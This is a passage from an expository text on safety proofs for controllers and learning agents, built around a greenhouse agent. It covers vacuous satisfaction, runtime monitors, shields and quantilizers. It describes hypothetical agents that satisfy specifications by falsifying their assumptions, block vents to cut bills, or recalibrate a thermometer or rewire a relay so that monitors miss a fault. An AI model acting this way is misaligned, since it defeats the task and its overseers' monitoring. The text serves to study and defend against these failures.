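The environment must satisfy at least one of the assumptions, and the component must keep every promise whose assumption is true. The owner then knows that crates that halve the heat loss will kill the plants but won't melt plastic fittings rated for 60 °C.

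Each further contract has a weaker assumption and a weaker promise. If the agent might insulate the walls until they lose only 20 W/K, the lowest temperature limit the owner can prove for the same heater is 25 + 3,000/20 = 175 °C.

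## Can a system satisfy its specification by making the assumption false?

Suppose a greenhouse agent's contract requires it to keep the air below 40 °C whenever the vents are clear. The agent can meet the contract by running the heater carefully, or by stacking crates against the vents, after which the contract permits any temperature. Blocking the vents is *vacuous satisfaction*, since "if A (the vents are clear), then G (the air is below 40 °C)" is true only because A is false.

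*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a football coach who promises the club's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. If the match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Most people would call this cheating, but a program that searches for any behaviour satisfying "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" will accept it.

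### Controllers built from a formula

*Reactive synthesis* is a search of this kind. An engineer writes down an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G, and a tool builds a controller that makes "if A, then G" true whatever the environment does. Wiltsche (2018) points out in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* that someone must still check the specification, though not the controller's program.

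The tool treats the problem as an endless game between the controller and its environment. It looks for a *strategy*, a rule that picks the controller's next move from the history so far, with which the controller wins every possible play. The scoring is simple:

| | A is false | A is true |
|---|---|---|
| G is broken | Win | Loss |
| G is kept | Win | Win |

The controller therefore wins even if it breaks its guarantee, as long as the environment's assumption fails too.

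In an example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that the environment never stops making requests and never repeats one before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can only repeat the request without a grant or stop making requests, and either one violates the assumption.

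Some tools use a stricter requirement, under which the controller must obey its own "never" rules at least until the environment breaks one of the "never" rules that apply to it. This excludes the controller that grants nothing, because it misses its deadline before the environment has done anything wrong. But if the controller only has to grant each request *eventually*, there is no deadline to miss, and a controller that refuses every request can satisfy the specification again.

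The environment may also include people. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's. The stabilizer guarantees a smooth total force as long as the pilot's own inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces already applied. A stabilizer that provokes the pilot into erratic steering would therefore satisfy its specification.

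### A robot that parks in the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) works through a small example in which a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells of the left and right columns, so both can move between rows only through the middle column.

The robot starts in the lower right, and its guarantee is that it keeps returning to both the upper left and the lower right forever. The obstacle, which is another robot, starts in the lower left, and the assumption is that it keeps returning to both the lower left and the upper right forever. In each round the obstacle moves first and the robot responds. Each can stay where it is or move to a free neighbouring cell.

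The robot needs the assumption, because an obstacle that sat in the middle column forever would make its task impossible. With the assumption, there is a sensible strategy:

1. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has passed through the lower middle to the upper middle.
2. The robot moves to the lower middle and waits for the obstacle to reach the upper right.
3. The robot moves to the upper middle and then to its goal in the upper left.
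4. Both go back in the same way, with the obstacle again going first.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a standard synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. If the obstacle sets off at once, the robot lets it pass into the upper row, then goes to the lower left and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never return to that cell. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves to the lower middle and stays there, trapping the obstacle in its corner so that it can never reach the upper right.

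In both cases the robot never reaches the upper left, so it fails at its task. It still satisfies the specification because it also stops the obstacle from doing what the specification assumes it will do.

This happens because the standard algorithm can give the same rank to a position from which the robot can reach its goal and to one from which the robot can only keep the obstacle from reaching its own goal. A strategy built from these ranks therefore doesn't distinguish between moving the robot toward its goal and blocking the obstacle.

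### Keeping the assumption possible

The repair that Majumdar and colleagues propose is an extra requirement called *non-conflictingness*. After every finite history, the environment must still be able to satisfy its assumption. Let L(f) be the set of infinite runs that can occur when the controller follows strategy f, and let pfx stand for all finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

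pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

This means that every beginning possible under f has some continuation under f in which A is true. The robot in the lower left fails this test once it has parked for good, because the obstacle can then never return to that cell.

This requirement can't be added to G and handled by the old algorithm, because G is a condition on single runs. Suppose a recording shows the robot in the lower left and the obstacle in the upper right, with neither ever moving again. The recording fits a robot that is blocking and will never leave, but it also fits one that is waiting and would have left as soon as the obstacle came to the upper middle. The two robots differ only in what they would have done if the obstacle had moved, so telling them apart requires looking at all the runs that a strategy allows, including those that didn't happen.

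Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. Synthesis tools typically start with a set of positions and add or remove some until the set stops changing, which is called computing a fixed point. The standard algorithm for this class of problems, GR(1), nests three such loops inside one another. The new one has a fourth, which accepts a waiting position only if some possible move, by either side, brings the robot closer to its goal. (If the robot could reach its own goals forever while shutting the obstacle out, the method first adds the obstacle's goals to the robot's list.)

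Adding the fourth loop does not raise the upper bound on the number of steps for algorithms that handle whole sets of positions at once. For n positions and d nested loops, that bound grows as n to the power ⌈d/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, so three and four loops both give n². For algorithms that go through positions one by one, the proven bound with four loops is worse than for the standard method.

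The new algorithm was about ten times slower on these mazes. With 20 rows, slugs took 21 seconds to find a blocking strategy with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds to find a strategy with 5,799 states. The comparison is a little unfair, since blocking is a much simpler task. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the standard algorithm's strategy had 3,926 states and the new one's had 6,000.

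### Other ways to rule out blocking

Control engineers required non-conflicting controllers long before this. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) connected that older work to *obliging games*. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) defines these as games in which the controller must achieve a strong objective in every run and always leave open a continuation that achieves a weak one. A controller is non-conflicting if it wins the game whose strong objective is "if the assumption A holds, so does the guarantee G" and whose weak objective is A. If the strong objective is G itself, the game is harder to win, because the controller must deliver G even when A fails. Bloem and colleagues' cooperative synthesis ranks several objectives. In the highest, the controller ensures both A and G by itself. In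 a lower one, it ensures G whenever A holds and keeps A possible. In one lower still, it can't ensure G but keeps open a future in which both hold. The controller pursues the highest objective it can achieve and moves to a higher one if the environment helps. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) instead assumes that the other players are competent, meaning they never use a strategy if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. This assumes more about the environment than Majumdar and colleagues do, since they only need it to reach its goals if nobody prevents it.

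Brenguier and colleagues also point out that the problem doesn't arise if the environment can make A true whatever the controller does. The controller then can't win by making A false, so plain "if A, then G" is safe. The obstacle that can jump is an example. For the greenhouse, this would require limiting what the agent can do so that it can't block the vents.

### Where "still possible" falls short

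Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment *can* satisfy its assumption in the model. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left to recharge its battery before going on to the upper right. In step 2 of the sensible strategy, the robot waits in the lower middle and blocks the obstacle's way back, so both wait forever. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting because the model doesn't include the battery.

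Their algorithm is also designed for assumptions that something happens again and again, but the greenhouse proof needs vents that are *never* blocked. Weakening this to "the vents are clear again and again" would allow the agent to block them every evening as long as someone could clear them later, and one warm evening with blocked vents can kill the plants.

Majumdar and Schmuck's version does allow "never" assumptions, but these can make every strategy fail the test. If leaves can fall on a vent in the model, they can make the assumption permanently false, and then even a strategy that never touches the vents fails. Designers can avoid this by leaving the leaves out of the game and adding "the agent never blocks a vent" to the guarantee. That is an ordinary rule about the agent's own moves and needs no new kind of synthesis.

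All these methods work on a finite game that lists every move, so they can't rule out a way of blocking the vents that the list omits. The proof also covers only the controller the tool built. An agent that learns by trial and error finds its own strategy, and nobody has checked whether that strategy keeps the assumption possible.

### Learners that change their own data

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a source the learner doesn't affect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when this is false. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by modeling its readers better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*, because the algorithm itself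 shifts the distribution of its inputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

A common protection is to make the learner short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from changes that pay off later. Krueger and colleagues tested this protection with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
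|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that optimizes only for its score in the current round should therefore always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did so.

The result changed with *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent was still trained only on the current round, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when agents were selected for copying.

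Q-learning, a different training method, sometimes failed without any copying. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received rewards of −½ after defecting and 0 after cooperating, and it didn't learn that defecting was better in each round.

The same thing could happen to a company with twenty greenhouses. Suppose it trains each agent to minimize only the current hour's heating bill, so that none has a reason to place crates now to lower the bill overnight. Every month it replaces the four agents with the highest bills with copies of the four with the lowest. If one agent has a habit of leaving crates against the vents, its bill will be low and the habit will spread, even though no agent planned this and the company never changed what it asked the agents to do.

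Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by rotating the agents through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an agent's investment went to the next agent. In most settings, this reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommenders more accurate but also sped up changes in the readers. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak learners could have missed it. The simulation was built to include such changes in readers, so it can't show how large they are in real services.

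### Does the agent gain by controlling the vents?

Designers can sometimes see such an incentive before training the agent. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision D and another is its utility U, the score it tries to maximize. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a means of raising U.

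To make this exact, let U(X_d) be the score the agent would get if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else stayed as it is under the agent's actual decision. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing D, some d makes

expected U(X_d) ≠ expected U

Suppose the agent decides where to put its crates for a ten-hour night at 5 °C, and a thermostat keeps the air at 20 °C. With the crates against the vents, the heater uses 1,500 W, or 15 kWh over the night. If the heat loss were what it would be with the crates in the shed, the heater would use 30 kWh. The bill would double, so the agent has a control incentive on the heat loss.

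Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check for this without the numbers. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it has a path of arrows from D through X to U. The greenhouse has such a path:

crate placement → heat loss → energy used → bill

The outdoor temperature also affects the bill, but no arrow leads from the agent's decision to the temperature. The agent would gain from a warmer night but can't cause one, so it has no control incentive on the temperature. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) found that the same kind of path test applies to what an agent *intends*.

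The crates also raise the peak temperature on the next warm evening, which is what kills the plants. That temperature has no effect on the heating bill, so the agent has no control incentive on it. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition leaves out side effects like this one. A designer who checked only for an incentive to overheat the greenhouse would find nothing wrong, so the designer also has to test for a control incentive on the proof's assumptions.

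Once the designer has found the path, they may be able to cut it. For a recommender that might manipulate its users, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of what the users originally liked. Changing the users' opinions then no longer raises the score. The greenhouse owner could base the agent's energy penalty on what a greenhouse with clear vents would have used in the same weather. The calculation has to keep using 200 W/K, because refitting that figure to recent records would let the crates affect the score again.

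This removes a reason to block the vents, but the agent may still leave crates there because it is convenient. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is. A path shows only that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers. If there is no path, the incentive is impossible for every set, however capable the agent is.

That second result would be very useful for a safety guarantee, but it holds only if the diagram includes every arrow. A designer who thinks the agent can only adjust the heater will draw no arrow from its decision to the heat loss, so the test will show no incentive to block the vents. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. For example, a diagram that was correct in February will be missing an arrow if the agent gets its first crates in March.

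## Can one detect that the world has left the range in which a model is valid?

A designer who can't foresee every arrow in the diagram can still watch the running system for signs that one is missing. In the approach described in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), engineers first verify a component on the assumption that its environment behaves properly, then check that assumption after deployment. The program that does the checking, called a *monitor*, has only a finite record of measurements to work from.

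### What a finite record can show

Suppose the assumption is that the vents are never blocked. One observation of a blocked vent settles the matter, because nothing that happens later can undo it. The record up to that moment is a *bad prefix*:

a finite record u is a bad prefix of property P if no infinite continuation of u satisfies P

A safety property has the form "this never happens". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that every safety property that can be violated has a bad prefix, which is a finite record that establishes the violation whatever happens next. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that a finite record can't generally establish that a safety property is satisfied, since a year of clear vents doesn't rule out a blocked one tomorrow.

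"The vents are clear again and again, forever" has no bad prefix, because even if the vents have been blocked for a year, somebody may still clear them. The robot maze assumption, that the obstacle keeps returning to two cells, has no bad prefix either, so no monitor could ever detect that it had failed. Adding a deadline fixes this, because "the vents are never blocked for more than an hour" does have bad prefixes.

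The record also contains only what the sensors pick up. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) shows that an observer with a partial view can't tell a run with a fault from a run without one if both produce the same observations. Bollig also shows that some faults always become visible eventually but can take arbitrarily long, so no deadline for detecting them exists.

Assumptions can fill gaps in the record, as in this example adapted from *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024). A caretaker inspects the greenhouse vents at minute 0, again between minutes 6 and 7, and again between minutes 15 and 16, and finds them clear each time. The inspections alone don't show whether the vents stayed clear in between, but if nobody can block a vent within ten minutes of an inspection, they were clear for the whole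 of the first 20 minutes. A monitor that uses such assumptions needs an extra verdict for records that contradict them. Whether the ten-minute assumption holds also depends on how fast the agent can move crates.

### Checks derived from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive a monitor from the model that somebody has already proved safe. Their example is a water tank that holds at most m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f in litres per second, where a negative flow drains the tank. The proof that the tank never overflows requires

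−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

At the highest flow this allows, the tank is just full when the controller next acts.

The obvious monitor would check whether the tank is overflowing, but by then it is too late to prevent it. ModelPlex instead takes two successive readings and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. A theorem prover does the hard part in advance and reduces the question to arithmetic. Besides the limit on f, the readings must satisfy

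x now = x before + f × t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and neither level below 0

Suppose the tank contains 60 litres and the flow is 0.5 litres per second. Ten seconds later it should contain 65 litres. If the sensor reads 68, three litres came from a source the model leaves out, and the proof no longer covers this run, even if the tank is far from full. If the readings match, the new state is one the model can reach, so it "inherits the safety proof", as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains.

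There are three kinds of ModelPlex monitor:

- A *model monitor* compares successive readings with the model, as in this example.
- A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves, and replaces any command that the model forbids.
- A *prediction monitor* checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next reading if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

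The prediction monitor is necessary because a wrong command can be stopped before it takes effect, but a model's errors can be detected only through their physical effects. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can often suspend itself and report an error. A car that has hit something can't undo the collision. The stated limit on the deviation is essential because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality may depart from the model by any amount between two readings.

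*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

### Seven minutes to notice, 81 minutes to harm

A monitor can protect the greenhouse only if there is a margin between the proved limit and the point of harm. Suppose the owner switches to hardier plants that survive up to 45 °C but keeps the 40 °C guarantee, and that it takes 1.2 MJ to warm this greenhouse by one degree. One evening it is 25 °C outside and 40 °C inside, with the heater at its full 3,000 W. According to the model, the air stays at 40 °C. But crates have halved the heat loss to 100 W/K, so the temperature after t seconds is

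T = 55 − 15 e^(−t/12,000)

where 12,000 seconds is the heat capacity divided by the heat loss. The air reaches 45 °C after 12,000 × ln(15/10) seconds, or about 81 minutes. It is half a degree above the prediction after 12,000 × ln(15/14.5) seconds, or about 7 minutes. If the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, there are 74 minutes left in which to act. In general, a monitor can prevent harm only if

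time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

Switching the heater off takes a second, so it easily meets this condition, but calling a gardener who lives an hour and a half away does not. The condition also fails when the change is fast. If the agent lit a 30 kW gas burner, the air would pass 45 °C in less than three and a half minutes, and a monitor that takes a reading every five minutes could miss the whole rise.

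The monitor can detect the blocked vents on a cold night, without waiting for a warm evening. On a 5 °C night, the crates let the heater hold the air at 20 °C with only 1,500 W. If the vents were clear, the air would cool by half a degree in about 7 minutes at that power. Because it doesn't cool, the monitor can report the problem weeks before the crates could kill a plant. The monitor has to read the heater's power as well as the temperature, because the temperature alone would look normal.

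A monitor that allows for sensor error can miss a gradual departure from the model. Suppose it compares each reading with the one taken a minute earlier and tolerates an error of half a degree every time. The crates never warm the air by more than 0.15 °C a minute beyond the prediction, so the alarm would not go off even when the air reached 55 °C. Half a degree a minute corresponds to 10 kW of unexplained heat, more than three times what the heater can supply. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this mistake by including the uncertainty in the model before proving it safe. If the greenhouse model allowed for 10 kW of extra heat, the proof would fail, and the designer would see that the monitor has to compare readings over longer periods.

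### When the agent can reach the thermometer

The thermometer has been accurate so far, but suppose the agent's job includes recalibrating sensors that drift. A thermometer that reads half a degree above the prediction looks much like one that has drifted. If the agent corrects it to match the model, the reading stays at 40 °C while the air warms toward 55 °C.

The record is then the same as it would be with clear vents. This is Bollig's case of two runs that an observer can't tell apart, so no monitor that relies on this record can raise a justified alarm. The time to detect is infinite, so even an instant response doesn't help.

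The agent in this example is only trying to do its job. An agent would have a further reason to adjust the thermometer if it were saving money by blocking the vents and would lose the saving when the alarm went off.

A second thermometer that the agent can't reach would solve this problem, provided that its reading also gets to the monitor unaltered. Sokolsky and colleagues found that this transmission needs checking even when nobody interferes, because software that passes inputs to a component may change their format. They therefore added a separate verification to ensure that an alarm corresponds to a violated assumption.

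### Acting safely under several models

If the designers have prepared several models, a monitor can help rule out the wrong ones as well as raise an alarm. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of models, each with its own proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set, and it removes a model as soon as a reading contradicts it. They prove that if one of the models is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, because the accurate model is never removed and the agent always obeys that model's limits.

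Suppose the greenhouse owner doesn't know whether the heat loss is 200, 100 or 20 W/K. Only 300 W of heating is safe under all three models. The agent runs the heater at 300 W on a 25 °C evening, with the air at 30 °C and the vents clear. Readings accurate to half a degree rule out the 20 W/K model after about 12 minutes and the 100 W/K model after about 23. The agent may then use the full 3,000 W.

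Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which the car's response to the accelerator was off by an unknown factor that changed between episodes but stayed the same within each one. Their agent never crashed during 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method led to 204 crashes.

The greenhouse's heat loss may change. If the agent leaves the vents clear for half an hour, the observations rule out the 100 W/K model, and if it then blocks the vents with the crates, no accurate model remains in the set. The owner could add a model in which someone may block the vents at any moment, but observing clear vents would never rule it out, so the low limit on heating would be permanent. Fulton and Platzer's version for multi-stage tasks restores all the models at the end of each stage, which helps if the change happens then.

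The algorithm can also be unsafe when used outside the conditions of the theorem. It permits an action if *every* remaining model rates the action as safe. Once the readings have contradicted every model, none is left to rate an action as unsafe, so the agent may do anything at a time when nobody understands the situation. A practical version would need a separate rule for this case, such as switching the heater off.

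### Betting that the data have not changed

Without a good physical model, a statistical test can at least show that the data have changed. Such tests usually assume *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the readings is equally likely. Greenhouse temperatures aren't exchangeable, since afternoons are warmer than nights, but the errors of a good forecast might be.

For each new reading, the test computes a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of readings so far that are at least as strange. If the readings are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as gambling against this even spread. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each reading, chooses a function f(p) whose average between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. After the reading,

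new capital = old capital × f(p)

On average the capital stays the same, which makes it a *conformal test martingale*. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applies a result that Jean Ville published in 1939, which implies that

probability that the capital ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

While the data are exchangeable, the capital therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 100, however long the test runs. An ordinary test with a 1% error rate, repeated every hour, would give a false alarm about every four days.

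One possible choice is f(p) = 1/(2√p). A reading with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so three of them multiply it by 125. But ordinary readings typically shrink the capital by about 18% each, and after 100 of them it is down to about four billionths. Reaching 100 would then take 15 readings with a p-value of 0.01. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews procedures that avoid this delay, such as a version of CUSUM, which compares the capital with its lowest point so far. These procedures limit how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

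The gambler also has to base the bets on the p-values rather than the full data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that under exchangeability, a martingale that uses the full data can't grow at all.

An agent's actions can easily break exchangeability. If the agent starts drying the air at night, the prediction errors may change and the capital may rise sharply, although every assumption of the safety proof still holds. The 1% limit doesn't cover this case, because the data have changed. The test can also miss a broken assumption, which is worse. If the crates have been against the vents since the first day, all the readings come from the same blocked greenhouse, so they can be perfectly exchangeable and trigger no alarm.

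Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that existing estimates of a world model's error often ignore the shifts a learning agent causes in its own data. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes measuring the model's error continuously and marking such routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, but its proposal at least ties the warning to places where the agent has little data.

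### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

A third approach, called *out-of-distribution detection* in machine learning, trains a detector to recognize inputs unlike those in the training data. This is difficult because the detector learns only from ordinary data, while the unfamiliar data could be almost anything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a necessary condition for such a detector to be learnable and proves that in several settings it is not. The paper adds that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

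*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learning. *Uniform* learning requires a single number of training examples to be enough in every case, while *non-uniform* learning lets the number depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. This only partly helps a safety guarantee, because the owner may not know how many examples their own case needs.

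High-dimensional data make the word "unfamiliar" itself less useful. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new data points almost never lie among the old ones once there are more than about a hundred dimensions. By "among" they mean inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the old points. An easier test already shows the effect. If a record consists of d independent measurements and there are N old records, the chance that a new one lies within the old range on every measurement is

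((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d

With 1,000 old records and 5,000 measurements, the chance that a new record falls inside the old range is about 1 in 22,000. An alarm that sounded for every record outside that range would therefore sound almost all the time.

The owner needs to know whether an unfamiliar reading matters for the guarantee. Zou makes this point about self-driving cars, which must both notice poor visibility and work out what it implies for safe driving. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore attach a separate monitor to each assumption of the proof. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates. For example, if the probabilities are 98% for clear vents, 95% for no other heat source and 97% for an accurate thermometer, and the three are independent,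 the probability that all three hold is about 90%. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety failures better than individual ones did.

### What should happen after an alarm

Ruchkin and colleagues list three responses: switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre, or asking a person for help. In ModelPlex, the backup is typically the controller from the verified model. This is a slight problem because the alarm may mean that the model is wrong, and the proof that the backup is safe depends on that model. A good backup therefore relies on fewer assumptions than the system it replaces. For example, switching off the heater cools the air whatever the state of the vents, as long as no compost heap or grow lamp is also heating it.

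Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. That is often true, but if a false alarm switches the heater off on a night at −5 °C, the air falls from 20 °C to freezing in less than three hours. A better response to an alarm is to limit the heater to 1,500 W. This keeps the air below 40 °C on a warm evening even with the crates in place, and on the cold night it keeps the greenhouse at 2.5 °C if the vents are clear. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent alarms as a sign that the designers should revise the model.

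A monitor will not respond to a problem in something the model leaves out. A ModelPlex monitor reads only the variables that change in the model, which for the water tank are flow, level and time. The greenhouse model does not include humidity. If the crates trap damp air and mould kills the plants at 20 °C, every temperature reading may still be consistent with vents partly open to a breeze or a slightly milder night, and the specification does not cover mould.

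The emergency response can depend on such a variable too. The owner plans to switch off the heater through a relay, and the model assumes that the relay works. If the agent has rewired the relay, or its contacts have welded together, the temperature record looks normal until the owner needs the relay. The owner can test it by using it to switch the heater off for ten minutes every day and checking whether the air cools as predicted.

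## Which assumptions can be enforced by restricting the agent's actions?

The owner has to keep testing the relay partly because the agent might have rewired it. If the agent had no access to the relay, the thermometer or the crates, the owner wouldn't need to predict what it would do with them and would have fewer assumptions to monitor. Restricting access can enforce only some assumptions, and computer security and control engineering both have results on which ones.

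### What a checkpoint can enforce

Suppose every command from the agent passes through a checkpoint, which sees the command before it takes effect and can stop the agent. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems work this way. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, the rules of the form "this never happens". The argument rests on what the checkpoint can know:

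- It sees only the run that is taking place, so the rule has to judge each run by itself.
- It can't see the future, so it has to stop a run that breaks the rule now, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

"Send no messages after reading a file" meets all three conditions. "Everyone eventually gets to use the printer" doesn't, because however long someone has waited, their turn might still come. "No secret leaks out" also fails, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and that other run isn't available to the checkpoint. Requiring a robot to always leave an obstacle *able* to reach its goals also involves comparing different runs, so no checkpoint can enforce exactly that.

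A checkpoint can often enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want. For example, the owner could forbid the agent to move crates at all. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless behaviour, and that the strictest rule forbids everything.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by restricting the agent's actions, because time passes whatever the agent does. For example, a monitor can detect a violation of the rule that no vent stays blocked for more than an hour. But if leaves have covered a vent for 59 minutes, stopping the agent will not clear it before the hour is up.

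### Events that nobody can veto

The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham had stated a general condition for this in 1987. They divided events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones. A restriction is achievable only if no uncontrollable event can break it. If K is the set of permitted histories, the condition is

if s is in K, u is uncontrollable, and u can happen after s, then s followed by u is also in K

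*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) applies a similar distinction in Schneider's setting. One of its example rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A checkpoint can enforce this rule by refusing logins, even though it can't prevent failures or clock ticks. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No checkpoint can enforce this one, because the rule is broken by a clock tick, which the checkpoint can't prevent. The paper shows that a program can determine in advance whether a rule is enforceable if a finite-state machine can recognize the rule. For rules written as context-free grammars, which can express more, no program can do this in every case.

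In the greenhouse, the owner can bar the agent from moving crates but can't bar the weather from changing:

| Assumption | What can break it | Does restricting the agent enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No crates against the vents | The agent, visitors | Only the agent's part |
| No leaves on the vents | Wind | No |
| At most 25 °C outside | Weather | No |
| No other source of heat | The agent, compost, visitors | Only the agent's part |
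| Accurate thermometer | The agent, ageing | Only the agent's part |

If a restriction fails the condition, Ramadge and Wonham's theory gives the largest achievable part of it. The supervisor intervenes earlier, at a controllable event, so that the uncontrollable one no longer does harm. Suppose the outdoor temperature might reach 35 °C instead of 25 °C. The owner can't prevent this but can limit the heater to 5 × 200 = 1,000 W, which keeps the air at or below 40 °C even then. If the outdoor temperature might reach 41 °C, no limit on the heater is enough.

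The table also assumes that the checkpoint recognizes every command that could move a crate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a ban has to cover them all. The greenhouse agent might move a crate with a robot arm, ask a gardener to do it, or order a delivery and have the driver leave it by the vents. A ban on commands to the arm covers only the first.

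### Shields that look ahead

In reinforcement learning, a checkpoint of this kind is called a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described how to build one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designers supply a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment responds, and an algorithm uses them to work out which actions are safe. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent learns as usual within those limits.

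The algorithm has to look further than the next step. Suppose the greenhouse has radiators that stay hot for an hour after the heater goes off. While they are hot, the air can warm by up to 3 °C an hour whatever the agent does. In the first hour after a cold start it can warm by up to 2 °C, and while the heater is off and the radiators are cold it doesn't warm at all. The algorithm finds the safe states as follows:

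1. It starts with all states in which the air is at most 40 °C.
2. It removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set. Hot radiators with the air above 37 °C go, because even switching off could lead to more than 40 °C.
3. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. Here one round is enough.

The shield allows an action only if every possible result is in the remaining set. At 36 °C with cold radiators, it therefore blocks the agent from switching the heater on. The air would reach at most 38 °C in the next hour, but the radiators would then be hot, and no action by the agent could rule out 41 °C an hour later.

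Later work has relaxed some of the requirements. Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) developed probabilistic shields, which block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available, and Kim and colleagues (2024) extended shielding to continuous states and actions. All of these guarantees hold only within the designers' model. If the model doesn't include crates, the shield will allow 3,000 W with the vents blocked.

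### Quantilizers

A restriction can also limit how hard the agent searches. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that starts from a *base distribution* of actions people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a human gardener might choose. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Let b(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) ≥ 0 its cost. Restricting the choice to a fraction q can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q, so

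Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q

and therefore

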